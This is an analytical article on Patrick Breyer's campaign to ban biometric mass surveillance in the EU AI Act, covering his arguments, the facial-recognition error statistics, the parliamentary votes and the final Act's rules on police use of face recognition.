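# Patrick Breyer's campaign against biometric mass surveillance in the EU AI Act

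## Who Breyer is, what ban he asked for, and his reasons

Patrick Breyer is a German jurist and civil liberties campaigner who sat in the European Parliament for the Pirate Party from July 2019 to July 2024. During those years the European Union wrote the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Breyer campaigned for the Act to ban what he and his allies call biometric mass surveillance, meaning technology that scans the faces, bodies or behaviour of everyone in a public space. The phrase is the campaigners' own and has no legal meaning in the Act, which uses the term "remote biometric identification" for identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Parliament adopted much of Breyer's demand in June 2023. The deal with national governments that December replaced it with conditional permissions, and he voted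 against the finished law in March 2024.

### A litigant in Parliament

Breyer first focused on data retention, the practice of making telephone and internet companies store every customer's connection records in case the police want them later. He wrote his doctoral thesis on it in Frankfurt, became a judge in Schleswig-Holstein in 2004, and helped found Germany's Pirate Party in 2006. He was still a member of the Working Group on Data Retention, a campaign group, when he wrote *EU-funded technology violates fundamental rights* (2021). He also sued often. In 2012 and 2020, after he filed complaints, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down rules on official access to telecoms customers' data. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed his case against compulsory registration of prepaid SIM cards.

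In 2019 Breyer won the German Pirates' only seat in the European Parliament. He and three Czech Pirates joined the Greens/EFA group, and he sat on the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs. By October 2021 he was coordinating the group's campaign for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, according to the civil liberties monitor Statewatch (2021).

His best-known case on this subject began before he took his seat. iBorderCtrl was a research project, funded with 4.5 million euros from the EU, to develop a lie detector for travellers. Before a trip to the EU, travellers would answer standard questions in front of a webcam at home, and software would judge from their expressions and behaviour whether the answers were true. Breyer asked to see the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The European Research Executive Agency (REA), which held them, released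 some in January 2019 but refused to release the rest, and he sued it in March. Biometric Update's *EU parliamentary group maps biometric mass surveillance across bloc, calls for ban* reports that he sued the European Commission, but the Court of Justice of the EU lists the case as Breyer v REA.

On 15 December 2021 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, partially annulled the agency's decision (Case T-158/19). The public could read what the papers said about the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general. What they said about iBorderCtrl itself, including its false positives and its risk of discrimination, stayed secret to protect the companies' commercial interests. Breyer appealed, and on 7 September 2023 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal (Case C-135/22 P). According to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm DeBandt, the Court of Justice found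 that the General Court had wrongly treated the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights as enough to satisfy the public's interest in checking whether they did, but that this error didn't change the result.

The documents probably did more for his later campaign than the judgments. In *iBorderCtrl*, his account of the affair, Breyer says the EU's home affairs commissioner had to admit that the project never evaluated the system's error rate, or whether the rate was higher for some groups of people. A partly redacted communications plan that came to light in April 2021 acknowledged that border use would need a new legal basis, and proposed to "foster such legal reforms" among lawmakers. Breyer is a plaintiff telling his own story, but the plan's wording is awkward for the Commission, which had publicly described iBorderCtrl as mere research.

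### The Commission's proposal and Breyer's demand

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, each settle a position on the draft. Negotiators from all three then agree on a text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must both approve it. In Parliament, one member leads on each file, and every other political group appoints a shadow rapporteur to negotiate on its behalf. Breyer was a shadow rapporteur for a 2021 report on AI in criminal law (Greens/EFA, *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance*, 2021). That report was a statement of opinion with no legal force.

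The argument over the AI Act depended on distinctions between three technologies. In real-time recognition, software compares each face filmed by a street camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and alerts an officer at once, or with no significant delay, if a face is similar enough. Retrospective recognition, which the Act calls "post" remote biometric identification, applies the same comparison later to recorded material. Behavioural surveillance is software that flags supposedly abnormal behaviour in public, with or without identifying anyone. Logan's *New German CCTV will use facial recognition and behaviour analysis* describes cameras with facial recognition in Frankfurt and an eight-year test of behaviour analysis in Mannheim.

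On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed to ban the police from using real-time recognition in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Police could still use it to search for particular victims of crime (such as missing children), to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of listed serious offences. A judge or an independent authority would have to approve each use, though in urgent cases approval could come afterwards. Retrospective recognition would remain legal but be classed as high-risk, which would make it subject to duties such as risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. The ban did not cover private companies or behavioural surveillance.

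Breyer had expected even less from the Commission's proposal. Two days before it was published, he said in Breyer and Jakubowska (2021), *Why we must stop biometric surveillance in the EU*, a conversation with Ella Jakubowska of the campaign network European Digital Rights, that the Commission seemed unwilling to propose any ban. He wanted a ban on all biometric surveillance of public spaces, whether the technology analysed faces or movement patterns. He included the detection of "unusual behaviour" in his criticism from early on, in his press release *Stop biometric mass surveillance now!* Other campaigners asked for slightly different bans. An open letter of 1 April 2021 from more than 50 organisations, summarised in eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire*, asked for a ban on "indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted" uses, which might still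 allow well-targeted ones. A letter that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, published after the proposal asked for a ban on all remote uses, by private as well as public bodies.

The ban Breyer asked for also covered retrospective recognition, which identifies people afterwards. Francesco Ragazzi of Leiden University, who wrote a study of the technology for Greens/EFA, told ActuIA that this can do more harm than live recognition, because an investigator can combine data from more sources.

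### Four arguments

Breyer's central argument is that a camera cannot pick out one wanted face without checking the others, so a search for a single person puts everyone who passes through a biometric check. An exception for suspects does not reduce the number of people scanned, and there would always be a reason to scan them, because courts always have many people on their wanted lists. Breyer (2023) therefore argued in *Historic vote*, his press release on Parliament's vote, that the exceptions governments were asking for would "effectively remove the ban". A day earlier, in a speech to the chamber that he published as *Artificial intelligence*, he had called them "window dressing".

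One reply to Breyer is that a judge can limit a deployment to one square on one afternoon, and that the police can delete the data of everyone who does not match. He is right about how the technology works. The disagreement is over whether checking a person for a match counts as surveillance if no record is kept. Breyer thinks it does, so deleting the data afterwards does not answer his objection.

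The second argument is that the technology makes mistakes, and more of them with some people than with others. In 2021 Breyer attributed this to training data consisting mostly of pictures of white men, and said that systems misidentify people with darker skin, especially women. He added that police justify the cameras by security, so the cameras go where police already watch most closely. He and Jakubowska both expected the surveillance to fall most heavily on migrants and other minorities.

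Breyer also argued that surveillance deters people. Those who know that a camera may identify them will think twice about joining a protest or standing out, and unlike a phone, "you cannot leave your face at home". On this view, behavioural surveillance is worse because the software reports people for being different. His evidence was thin. It consisted of accounts of citizens in Belgrade, where the government had begun a large biometric surveillance project, who stayed away from protests for fear of ending up in a police database.

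His last argument, made in 2023, is that governments use exceptions as "instruction manuals" for new surveillance laws. A ministry learns exactly what it may legalise from a clause meant as an outer limit, and then legalises it. In 2021 he had pointed to the pandemic, when authorities turned face surveillance on people breaking quarantine, and to CCTV and the tracking of mobile phones, where exceptional use became normal. This is a slippery slope argument, but he gives a mechanism, which such arguments often lack. The iBorderCtrl communications plan is a small example of the same habit of building the technology first and finding the law for it later.

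### Where the 99% comes from

Breyer supported the second argument with a figure, but described it differently over time. The Greens/EFA release of October 2021 refers to "error rates of up to 99%". A later release, Breyer's *EU governments open the door for biometric mass surveillance in public spaces*, changes this to "error rates (false positives)". In his speech of June 2023 he said that "up to 99% of citizens have been falsely reported as suspects", and the next day's release refers to false alarm rates. None of the four cites a source for the figure. Taken literally, the speech's claim is false, since no system has reported nearly every citizen as a suspect.

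The closest published figure is 98%, from Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group that in 2018 examined early facial recognition trials by London's Metropolitan Police. ITPro's *Facial recognition technology is "dangerously inaccurate"* reports that the police had stored the biometric data of 102 innocent people through using the technology. A Verge article from the same summer (copy at thevergetoday.pages.dev) reports two correct matches up to then. That makes 102 errors in 104 matches, or 98%. It is unclear whether Breyer rounded this up or had another trial in mind.

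The 98% figure is the share of the system's alerts that were wrong. It differs from the false-match rate, which is the share of innocent passers-by whom the system wrongly flags. The false-match rate can be tiny even when most alerts are false. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the system detects nine of the ten. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 100 of the other 99,990, so about 92% of the roughly 109 alerts the police receive are false. At a rate of 0.001%, there is about one false alert alongside the nine correct ones.

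| False-match rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 9 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9 | 10% |

The top row describes a real case, the German federal police's test of face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station from August 2017 to July 2018. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* reports that the system mistook about one in 200 passers-by for a wanted person, or some 600 a day. If equally accurate software scanned a crowd with ten wanted people in it, Breyer's 99% figure would be nearly right.

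When a system searches a big crowd for rare faces, false alerts outnumber correct ones only if the false-match rate is higher than the share of passers-by whom the system correctly picks out. In the example, that share is nine in 100,000, or 0.009%, and at any false-match rate below it most alerts are right. heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance* holds that statistical laws make the problem hard to correct, which comes close to the stronger claim that false alarms must overwhelm any such search.

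### London, then and now

The AI Act does not bind the British police, but the bad early figures and some detailed recent ones come from the Met's use of the technology. Big Brother Watch counted 95 people misidentified by the Met's system at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival. Black (2019) reported that researchers who attended six later trials could verify only eight of 42 matches as correct. The other 81% were wrong or unconfirmed, which is bad but below 99%.

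The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) lists ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%, and 962 arrests. If each arrest began with a correct alert, at most about 1% of the alerts were false, almost exactly the reverse of Breyer's ratio. Deployments at the 2025 carnival led to 61 arrests. These are the force's own figures, and the false-alert rate does not count wanted people who walked past undetected. A police force can reduce false alerts by requiring a closer match, but it will then miss more of the people it seeks.

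A trial on the London railways shows why neither percentage is enough on its own. By June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The failure rate was 100% as a share of alerts, but about one in 330,000 as a share of faces scanned. The main problem was usefulness rather than accuracy, since the trial went on past 500,000 faces and cost £320,000 without producing an arrest, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

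The new figures are less favourable to the police on discrimination. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts concerned black people, according to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met answered that the sample is very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. If 30% were, it would do so about one time in 600. The make-up of the watchlist could also explain the imbalance, because the system confuses passers-by with the people on it, but then the complaint would be about whom the police chose to list rather than about the software.

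Breyer told Parliament in June 2023 that biometric mass surveillance had found "not a single terrorist" and prevented no attack. Preventing attacks had been one of the hopes at Südkreuz. Nabert reported in the weekly *Jungle World* that the federal police wrote of recognising dangerous people before they struck, which can only work if the attacker's face is already on the list. The London arrests do not contradict Breyer on terrorism. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that courts were looking for 549 of the people arrested in 2024–25 and the Met for 347. The Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using live facial recognition* includes the cases of a man accused of robbing a watch seller with a machete, whom officers stopped in Stratford in April 2025, and a convicted sex offender who had broken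 a court order, neither of which is a terrorism case. Breyer's broader claim in 2023, that the technologies were "not nearly reliable enough to be of any use", has not held up as a general statement.

### What better accuracy leaves standing

The police base their case on those 962 arrests, over a quarter of which concerned violence against women and girls. The Met says that some of the people arrested might otherwise have stayed at large and taken officers far longer to find. No false alert led to an arrest that year. Officers spoke to six of the ten people wrongly flagged, each for under five minutes. The system deletes the biometric data of anyone who is not wanted. Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, says in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail if criminals get ahead of it in technology. The Met also cites 85%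 support among Londoners, though according to the BBC the survey question was about finding serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk.

The case is decent, but the arrest count doesn't show how many of these people ordinary police work would have caught. Big Brother Watch objects that the Met's statistics don't show the officer hours behind each arrest, and that facial recognition has led to false arrests elsewhere in London.

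None of this weakens Breyer's first argument, because even a system that never made a mistake would have to scan everyone who passed. The Met scanned more than 3,100 faces for each arrest in 2024–25. In a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, over 470,000 people passed and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about 2,700 people per arrest.

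Breyer's claim about error is now much weaker, at least for a well-run system, and he would have done better to base it on false matches per passer-by from the start. His argument about where police put the cameras and whom they put on watchlists still holds. London's Metropolitan Police says it concentrates deployments in areas with more crime.

Greater accuracy may even deter more protesters, since they have more to fear from a camera that reliably recognises them than from one that usually gets it wrong. In a related British case, Shaun Thompson, whom a Met camera wrongly identified in February 2024, and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch argued that the Met's use of facial recognition violated the rights to private life, expression and assembly in the European Convention on Human Rights. Pinsent Masons' *Facial recognition ruling opens door to wider police deployment* reports that they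 lost. The ruling settles what the law allows the Met to do, but not whether the technology keeps people from protesting. As evidence of that effect, Breyer offered mostly his Belgrade anecdotes.

The "instruction manuals" argument is a prediction about governments, so error rates can't test it. If anything, good results speed up the expansion Breyer feared. The Met cited its 2025 figures as a reason to deploy the technology more often, and after Croydon it announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

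## How a parliamentary majority for a ban was built, 2021 to June 2023

### Three letters to the Commission

In spring 2021, while the Commission was finishing its proposal, members of the European Parliament sent it three letters asking for limits on AI. Breyer initiated one of them.

The first letter, which eucrim dates to 8 March, had 116 signatories. *116 MEPs agree* (2021), published by Jakubowska's network, European Digital Rights (EDRi), lists the five members who led it. They included Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who later co-led Parliament's work on the AI Act, and Breyer's Czech Pirate colleague Marcel Kolaja, but not Breyer. The signatories supported an earlier appeal by 62 organisations that covered issues from surveillance of workers to access to social security. They committed themselves to very little on cameras, asking only that the law include "the possibility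 to ban or prohibit" uses of AI that are incompatible with fundamental rights.

On 13 April 2021 a draft of the Commission's proposal leaked to the press, and two days later Breyer and 39 other members of the European Parliament wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and five of her colleagues. European Pirates' *Open letter* (2021) names him as the initiator. In *To the European Commission* (Breyer, Alametsä, Andresen and colleagues, 2021), the members pointed out that the draft banned indiscriminate surveillance only of "all natural persons", and that no system could watch eight billion people. They objected to an exemption for authorities protecting public security, arguing that governments always justify mass surveillance that way. They also warned that the draft's rules on biometric identification could become a legal basis for surveillance that data protection law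 then prohibited, much the same complaint that Breyer made two years later about "instruction manuals".

Alexandra Geese, a German Green, drafted the letter of 16 April, according to *EU urged to ban 'discriminatory' AI tools that detect gender or sexuality* (Asher-Schapiro, 2021). The letter was mainly about software that labels people by gender, sexuality, race or disability. The figure of 61 members counts everyone who signed at least one of the two April letters, as *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (Reclaim Your Face, 2021) explains. The signatories came from groups as far apart as The Left and the far-right Identity and Democracy. The campaign's list of groups does not include the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest in Parliament.

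In his letter to the Commission, Breyer said a ban was "what a majority of citizens want". The evidence was a YouGov survey in ten EU countries that March. Greens/EFA reported that 55% of respondents who took a position opposed facial recognition in public spaces. That figure excludes undecided respondents, so opponents may have been fewer than half of those surveyed.

Von der Leyen (2021) replied to Breyer on 10 May, agreeing that unconditional use of the technology could give people "a feeling of constant surveillance" and keep them from assembling freely. She said the leaked draft did not reflect the Commission's final position. By then the Commission had published its proposed ban, and she defended its three exceptions as narrow because each use would have to be strictly necessary and limited in time and place, and a country would first need a national law allowing it.

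The ban appeared six days after Breyer's letter, but the leaked draft dated from January, so the Commission may have changed its mind well before he wrote.

### The campaign outside Parliament

Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that included EDRi and the digital rights group Access Now, did most of the public campaigning. AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International joined as partners. The coalition listed Breyer as one of four members of Parliament who supported it. EDRi also coordinated the open letter of 1 April 2021, which Access Now and AlgorithmWatch signed. On 7 June, Amnesty and more than 170 organisations published a worldwide call for a ban, according to Amnesty's Swedish section.

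In January 2021 the coalition started a European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's formal petition procedure. An initiative needs a million signatures and support from at least seven member states, according to eucrim's *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance*. If it succeeds, the Commission has to respond but does not have to propose a law.

The Reclaim Your Face European Citizens' Initiative closed on 1 August 2022 with almost 80,000 signatures, about 8% of the million it needed. Nearly 30,000 of them came from Germany. More than half of the signatories had signed by 1 April 2021, based on the count in Statewatch's *To protect fundamental rights, a ban on biometric mass surveillance is needed* (2021). Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) notes that only six of 90 initiatives had reached a million signatures, and that all six used targeted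 advertising on social media, which a privacy campaign could hardly do.

Breyer's press release on the June 2023 vote gives a figure three times higher, referring to "a petition of 250,000 citizens", which is wrong as a description of the citizens' initiative. The nearest match is in EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), which counts a quarter of a million people who had "supported" the campaign's demand but doesn't describe them as signatories of one petition. The total may include other petitions, such as one against software that detects gender or sexuality, for which Access Now, the LGBT+ group All Out and others collected 30,000 signatures in 2021.

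The coalition had more success with institutions. On 18 June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's two data protection bodies, adopted a joint opinion calling for a ban (Pingen 2021, *EDPB/EDPS Joint Opinion on Commission's AI Proposal*). That November Germany's new governing parties promised in their coalition agreement to rule out biometric recognition in public. Members of the European Parliament who wanted a ban could now cite the EU's own regulators and the government of its most populous member state.

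### October 2021: a resolution and a study

Parliament first voted on the issue on 6 October 2021, in a resolution on AI in criminal law. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, was rapporteur, and Breyer was shadow rapporteur. The resolution passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). It was not legally binding, but the vote showed where the groups stood. According to *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* (Rogal, 2021), the Social Democrats, the liberal group Renew Europe and Greens/EFA all voted for it without exception, and all but seven EPP members voted against.

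Both sides agreed that the police could make good use of AI, but they disagreed over how much to prohibit. Vitanov spoke of people arrested after a false facial match and said that the victims were always the poor, immigrants, people of colour or Eastern Europeans. Tom Vandenkendelaere of the EPP warned against throwing out the baby with the bathwater. Ylva Johansson, the home affairs commissioner, credited digital technology with the quick arrest of the suspected killers of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries that July. She denied that Europe had to choose between protecting rights and protecting lives. Her example shows that technology can help solve a murder, but Rogal's report doesn't indicate that the case involved scanning crowds in public, which the resolution opposed.

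The resolution's wording helped to keep the majority together. According to the Greens/EFA summary, the key paragraph supported a ban on processing biometric data for law enforcement where this would lead to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces. Breyer could read that as covering any search of a crowd. Members who thought a judge's order made a search targeted could also vote for it and still want exceptions later. The resolution also called for an end to predictive policing based on behavioural data, to private face databases such as Clearview AI's, and to iBorderCtrl, the project whose documents Breyer had sued to see.

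Nineteen days later Greens/EFA published Ragazzi's study, *Current Practices of Biometric Mass Surveillance in the European Union*, with an online map of the systems. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, had commissioned the study, and she, Breyer and Ragazzi presented it together. Ragazzi surveyed tests and deployments across the EU and gathered evaluations and warnings from data protection authorities. The presentation featured an experiment at Zaventem airport in Brussels and the test at Berlin's Südkreuz station.

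According to Greens/EFA (2021), the study found that the technology was spreading and that government agencies had ignored or fought the authorities' warnings. Bricmont said that some experiments had no legal authorisation. Breyer stressed that projects had missed their goals, that false-positive rates were high, and that software had mistaken hugs for suspicious behaviour. A political group already campaigning for a ban paid for the study, so the choice of examples deserves some caution. The finding that such systems were already in use in Europe is easier to check, and it mattered politically because members were no longer voting on a hypothetical technology.

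### From amendments to a compromise

Breyer's civil liberties committee and the internal market committee shared the lead on the AI Act. Benifei led for one and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for the other. In May 2022, 53 organisations asked members to make the Commission's ban apply to private companies as well as public bodies, cover retrospective recognition, and have no exceptions (Reclaim Your Face, *Members of the European Parliament*, 2022).

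Benifei supported all of this. Tudorache had said a year earlier that prohibition was the wrong approach, but in May 2022 he announced amendments for a wider ban. He accepted all the campaign's demands except the one on retrospective recognition. Reclaim Your Face attributes this change to a meeting with him and to the views of his colleagues in other groups. The change mattered because a majority without the EPP needed the liberals.

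When members tabled their amendments in June, the campaign announced that 177 of them supported a stronger ban, though far fewer had signed an amendment for one. According to Reclaim Your Face's *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance*, 24 members tabled a complete ban, and the campaign counted them as 158 because some were acting for their whole group or negotiating on its behalf. Another 18 wanted a complete ban on real-time recognition only, and one more wanted to delete the exceptions. These figures add up to 177, which seems to be how the campaign reached its total. Fourteen members, including both of the EPP's shadow rapporteurs, wanted a looser ban.

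In March 2023 about 40 members wrote to the French Parliament to oppose AI surveillance for the 2024 Paris Olympics. Agence Europe quoted a passage from the letter about "suspicion machines" that denounce countless citizens and teach conformity. Breyer used almost the same words in a press release that June, so he probably helped write the letter.

That spring, negotiators from all seven political groups agreed on a compromise. It banned all real-time biometric recognition in public and allowed retrospective recognition only by police with a judge's authorisation. This was a little stricter than Tudorache had asked for and clearly less strict than Benifei's complete ban.

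### What the committees voted on in May 2023

On 11 May 2023 the two committees approved the whole report by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. Breyer voted in favour, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023). He called a different, closer vote, of 57 to 36 with 10 abstentions, a "historic breakthrough", according to Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote*.

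The vote Breyer cited and the final vote must be different ballots, since the first totals 103 votes and the second 102. Biometric Update does not identify the first. It was most likely a separate vote on the biometric bans, because Breyer was commenting on surveillance and the split resembles the one in October 2021. If so, it is a better measure of support for a ban than the final vote.

The final vote is a poor measure of support for the ban, because members were voting on a long law about many kinds of AI and biometric surveillance was only one part of it. The 83 votes in favour included 26 from EPP members, whose group tried to weaken the ban a month later. Four of the seven votes against came from The Left, and three of those four members had supported the campaign. Cornelia Ernst and Kateřina Konečná had signed Breyer's letter in 2021, and Konečná and Anne-Sophie Pelletier were on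 Reclaim Your Face's short list of parliamentary supporters.

### The plenary of 14 June 2023

By the 7 June deadline for amendments, surveillance had become the main point of contention. The EPP wanted to restore exceptions to the ban on real-time recognition. Patrick Breyer's *AI Act* (2023) describes the EPP's amendments as covering much the same cases as the Commission's three exceptions and requiring a court order. The argument for them was public safety, including the hope of stopping terrorist attacks, and was largely the same one von der Leyen had made to Breyer two years before.

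Breyer and EDRi were both campaigning against the amendments. Breyer called the court order "a mere formality". EDRi accused the EPP of breaking a deal its own negotiators had made, and cited press reports that the group was courting conservative voters before the 2024 European elections. The accusation is fair up to a point, but the EPP's negotiators had wanted a looser ban since at least June 2022.

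Members of the liberal, Social Democrat, Green and Left groups tabled an amendment to ban automated behavioural surveillance in public. Breyer argued for it by citing plans in France and Hamburg for software that would report "abnormal" behaviour to the police.

Both attempts failed. Parliament voted on several of the biometric provisions separately, and EDRi puts the majorities for them at between 38 and 94 votes. According to Breyer, the ban on behavioural surveillance lost by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions, a margin of 29 (EDRi gives 27). The ban would have passed if 15 of its opponents had switched sides, and the campaigners' narrowest win would have been reversed if 20 supporters had done so.

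Parliament then adopted the report with 499 votes in favour, without changing the text the committees had agreed. Its position on the technologies at issue compared with the Commission's proposal and Breyer's demand as follows.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Breyer's demand | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recognition by police | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned | Banned |
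| Real-time recognition by companies | Not banned | Banned | Banned |
| Retrospective recognition | Permitted as high-risk | Banned | Banned, except for police with a judge's authorisation |
| Behavioural surveillance | Not banned | Banned | Not banned |

Parliament also voted to ban software that sorts people by skin colour, gender or other sensitive characteristics from their biometric data. It voted to ban emotion recognition by police, border authorities, employers and schools, as well as the scraping of images to build face databases. Other systems for biometric identification, categorisation or emotion recognition would count as high-risk. Unlocking a phone with one's face would stay legal.

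Breyer headed his press release "EU Parliament to ban biometric mass surveillance", an overstatement by his own definition of the term. He conceded the defeat on behavioural surveillance in the first paragraph but never mentioned that police could still use retrospective recognition. He also issued a version jointly with the three Czech Pirates, in which one of them, Mikuláš Peksa, praised an amendment against recognising people's behaviour in public, although Parliament had just declined to ban that practice.

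Among the allies, EDRi called the vote the campaign's biggest achievement so far but regretted the gap for retrospective recognition, which it considers as harmful as live recognition. Amnesty International (2023) also welcomed the ban and said that no technical or other fix could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights.

Talks with the Council began almost immediately after the vote. The Council's official position, with which Germany and Austria had openly disagreed, had wider exceptions and weaker safeguards than the Commission's original proposal. Several governments had already said they would not accept a ban on biometric identification.

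## What the final deal allows, and whether Breyer's objections hold

### Three days in December 2023

National governments went into the trilogue wanting exceptions for their police, including for predictive policing software, which forecasts crimes or offenders. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported that by November 2023 Parliament was seriously considering whether to accept limited real-time recognition in exchange for concessions elsewhere.

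The decisive round of talks ran from 6 to 8 December. More than 20 hours in, AlgorithmWatch, in *AI Act drama*, accused the governments of putting extreme pressure on sleep-deprived members of Parliament. It said the governments wanted to keep three things legal: software that sorts people by sexual preference, emotion recognition for asylum seekers, and retrospective recognition of protesters. AlgorithmWatch was campaigning for a ban, but the outcome fits its account, since of the three the finished Act bans only sorting by sexual preference.

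The negotiators settled late on Friday 8 December. The table compares the final Act with the position Parliament had taken that June.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time recognition by police | Banned | Banned, with three exceptions |
| Real-time recognition by companies | Banned | Permitted as high-risk |
| Retrospective recognition | Banned, except for police with a judge's authorisation | Permitted as high-risk; police need authorisation for some searches |
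| Behavioural surveillance | Not banned | Not banned |
| Emotion recognition | Banned for police, border authorities, employers and schools | Banned for employers and schools, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits | Banned | Banned for traits such as race and religion, with an exception for police data |
| Scraping images to build face databases | Banned | Banned |

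Parliament's negotiators accepted rules on cameras close to those in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and made most of their gains elsewhere. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the Act bans more practices than the Commission had proposed. The added bans cover scraping, emotion recognition at work and school, sorting people by sensitive traits, and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. The negotiators also secured a requirement that some retrospective searches be authorised, which the Commission had not proposed.

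Brando Benifei, who co-led the talks for Parliament, said that "the effort was worth it", according to Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. His view is defensible if the deal is compared with the 2021 proposal, but he gave up most of the ban that Breyer had campaigned for and Parliament had voted for six months earlier.

### The limit that disappeared

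Parliament announced in December 2023 that police could use retrospective recognition only against serious crime. In January 2024 it emerged that the legal text contained no such limit. The limit was already missing from the version the Council had drafted by 22 December, two weeks after the deal, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*, which draws on Politico's reporting. In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, Breyer complained that the text fell short of Parliament's own press release.

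Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, protested too. She said the change had not been part of the December agreement and would let police use retrospective recognition without a court's approval. She called the text an "attack on civil rights" and compared the powers in it to those of authoritarian states such as China. Hahn belonged to Renew, the same group as Parliament's other lead negotiator, Dragoş Tudorache, so her protest is harder to dismiss as opposition politics than Breyer's. Her protest did not change the wording, and on 13 March 2024 Parliament adopted the negotiated text in place of its June 2023 amendments, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) records.

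### When police may scan faces live

Since 2 February 2025 the Act has prohibited the police from using real-time recognition in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
2. to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
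3. to locate or identify someone suspected of a listed offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The European Commission's *Annex II* lists 16 entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping and armed robbery, but also drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage. Burglary, fraud and shoplifting are not on the list. The four-year test uses the maximum sentence in law, not the sentence a suspect is likely to get, so a small-time drug dealer could in theory qualify.

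The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines have been available in all EU languages since July 2025 and are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Even for a permitted purpose, the country must first pass a law that sets out which of the purposes and offences it accepts, and send that law to the Commission within 30 days. Without a national law, the ban has no exceptions there. The police must then assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, including those of passers-by, and register it in a non-public section of an EU database.

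They also need permission from a court or an independent administrative authority for each use. The European Commission's *Recital 35* calls this permission "express and specific". The court or authority must be satisfied, based on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and that its duration, area and targets are limited to what is strictly necessary. In the European Commission's view, a prosecutor or investigating judge who supervises the police work in question is not independent enough to decide.

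In an emergency, the police can start scanning first, but must ask for permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. Even with permission, they cannot make a decision that has adverse legal effects for someone, such as jailing them, based only on a match.

After each use, the police notify the data protection authority and the authority that enforces the Act. Both report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes combined figures. The public will learn how often police used the technology but probably not where, because the Commission expects to leave out details such as locations and cameras.

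These rules bind only the police and those acting for them. A shopping centre does not break the ban if it scans faces on its own account to catch shoplifters, but it does if it scans them at the request of the police. Data protection law may still prohibit a business from scanning on its own account. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, formally warned a supermarket that was using live facial recognition against shoplifters.

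### What police may do with recordings

Article 26(10), as published in the European Commission's *Article 26*, covers retrospective recognition and is looser on almost every point. When police search recordings for someone suspected or convicted of an offence, they need permission from a court or an administrative authority. The authority's decision must be binding and open to challenge in court, but the Act does not require the authority to be independent. Police can request permission up to 48 hours after they start, without showing that the case was urgent. The search can concern any criminal offence, as long as it is strictly necessary to investigate that offence. Countries can set stricter rules but do not have to pass a law before their police can use the technology.

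Police need no permission for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a camera films an unknown man breaking a shop window, this exemption seems to let police compare his face with a database of police photographs. They need permission if they then want to trace him through the city's recordings. Identifying an unknown person is probably the most common use of the technology, so Hahn was largely right about court approval.

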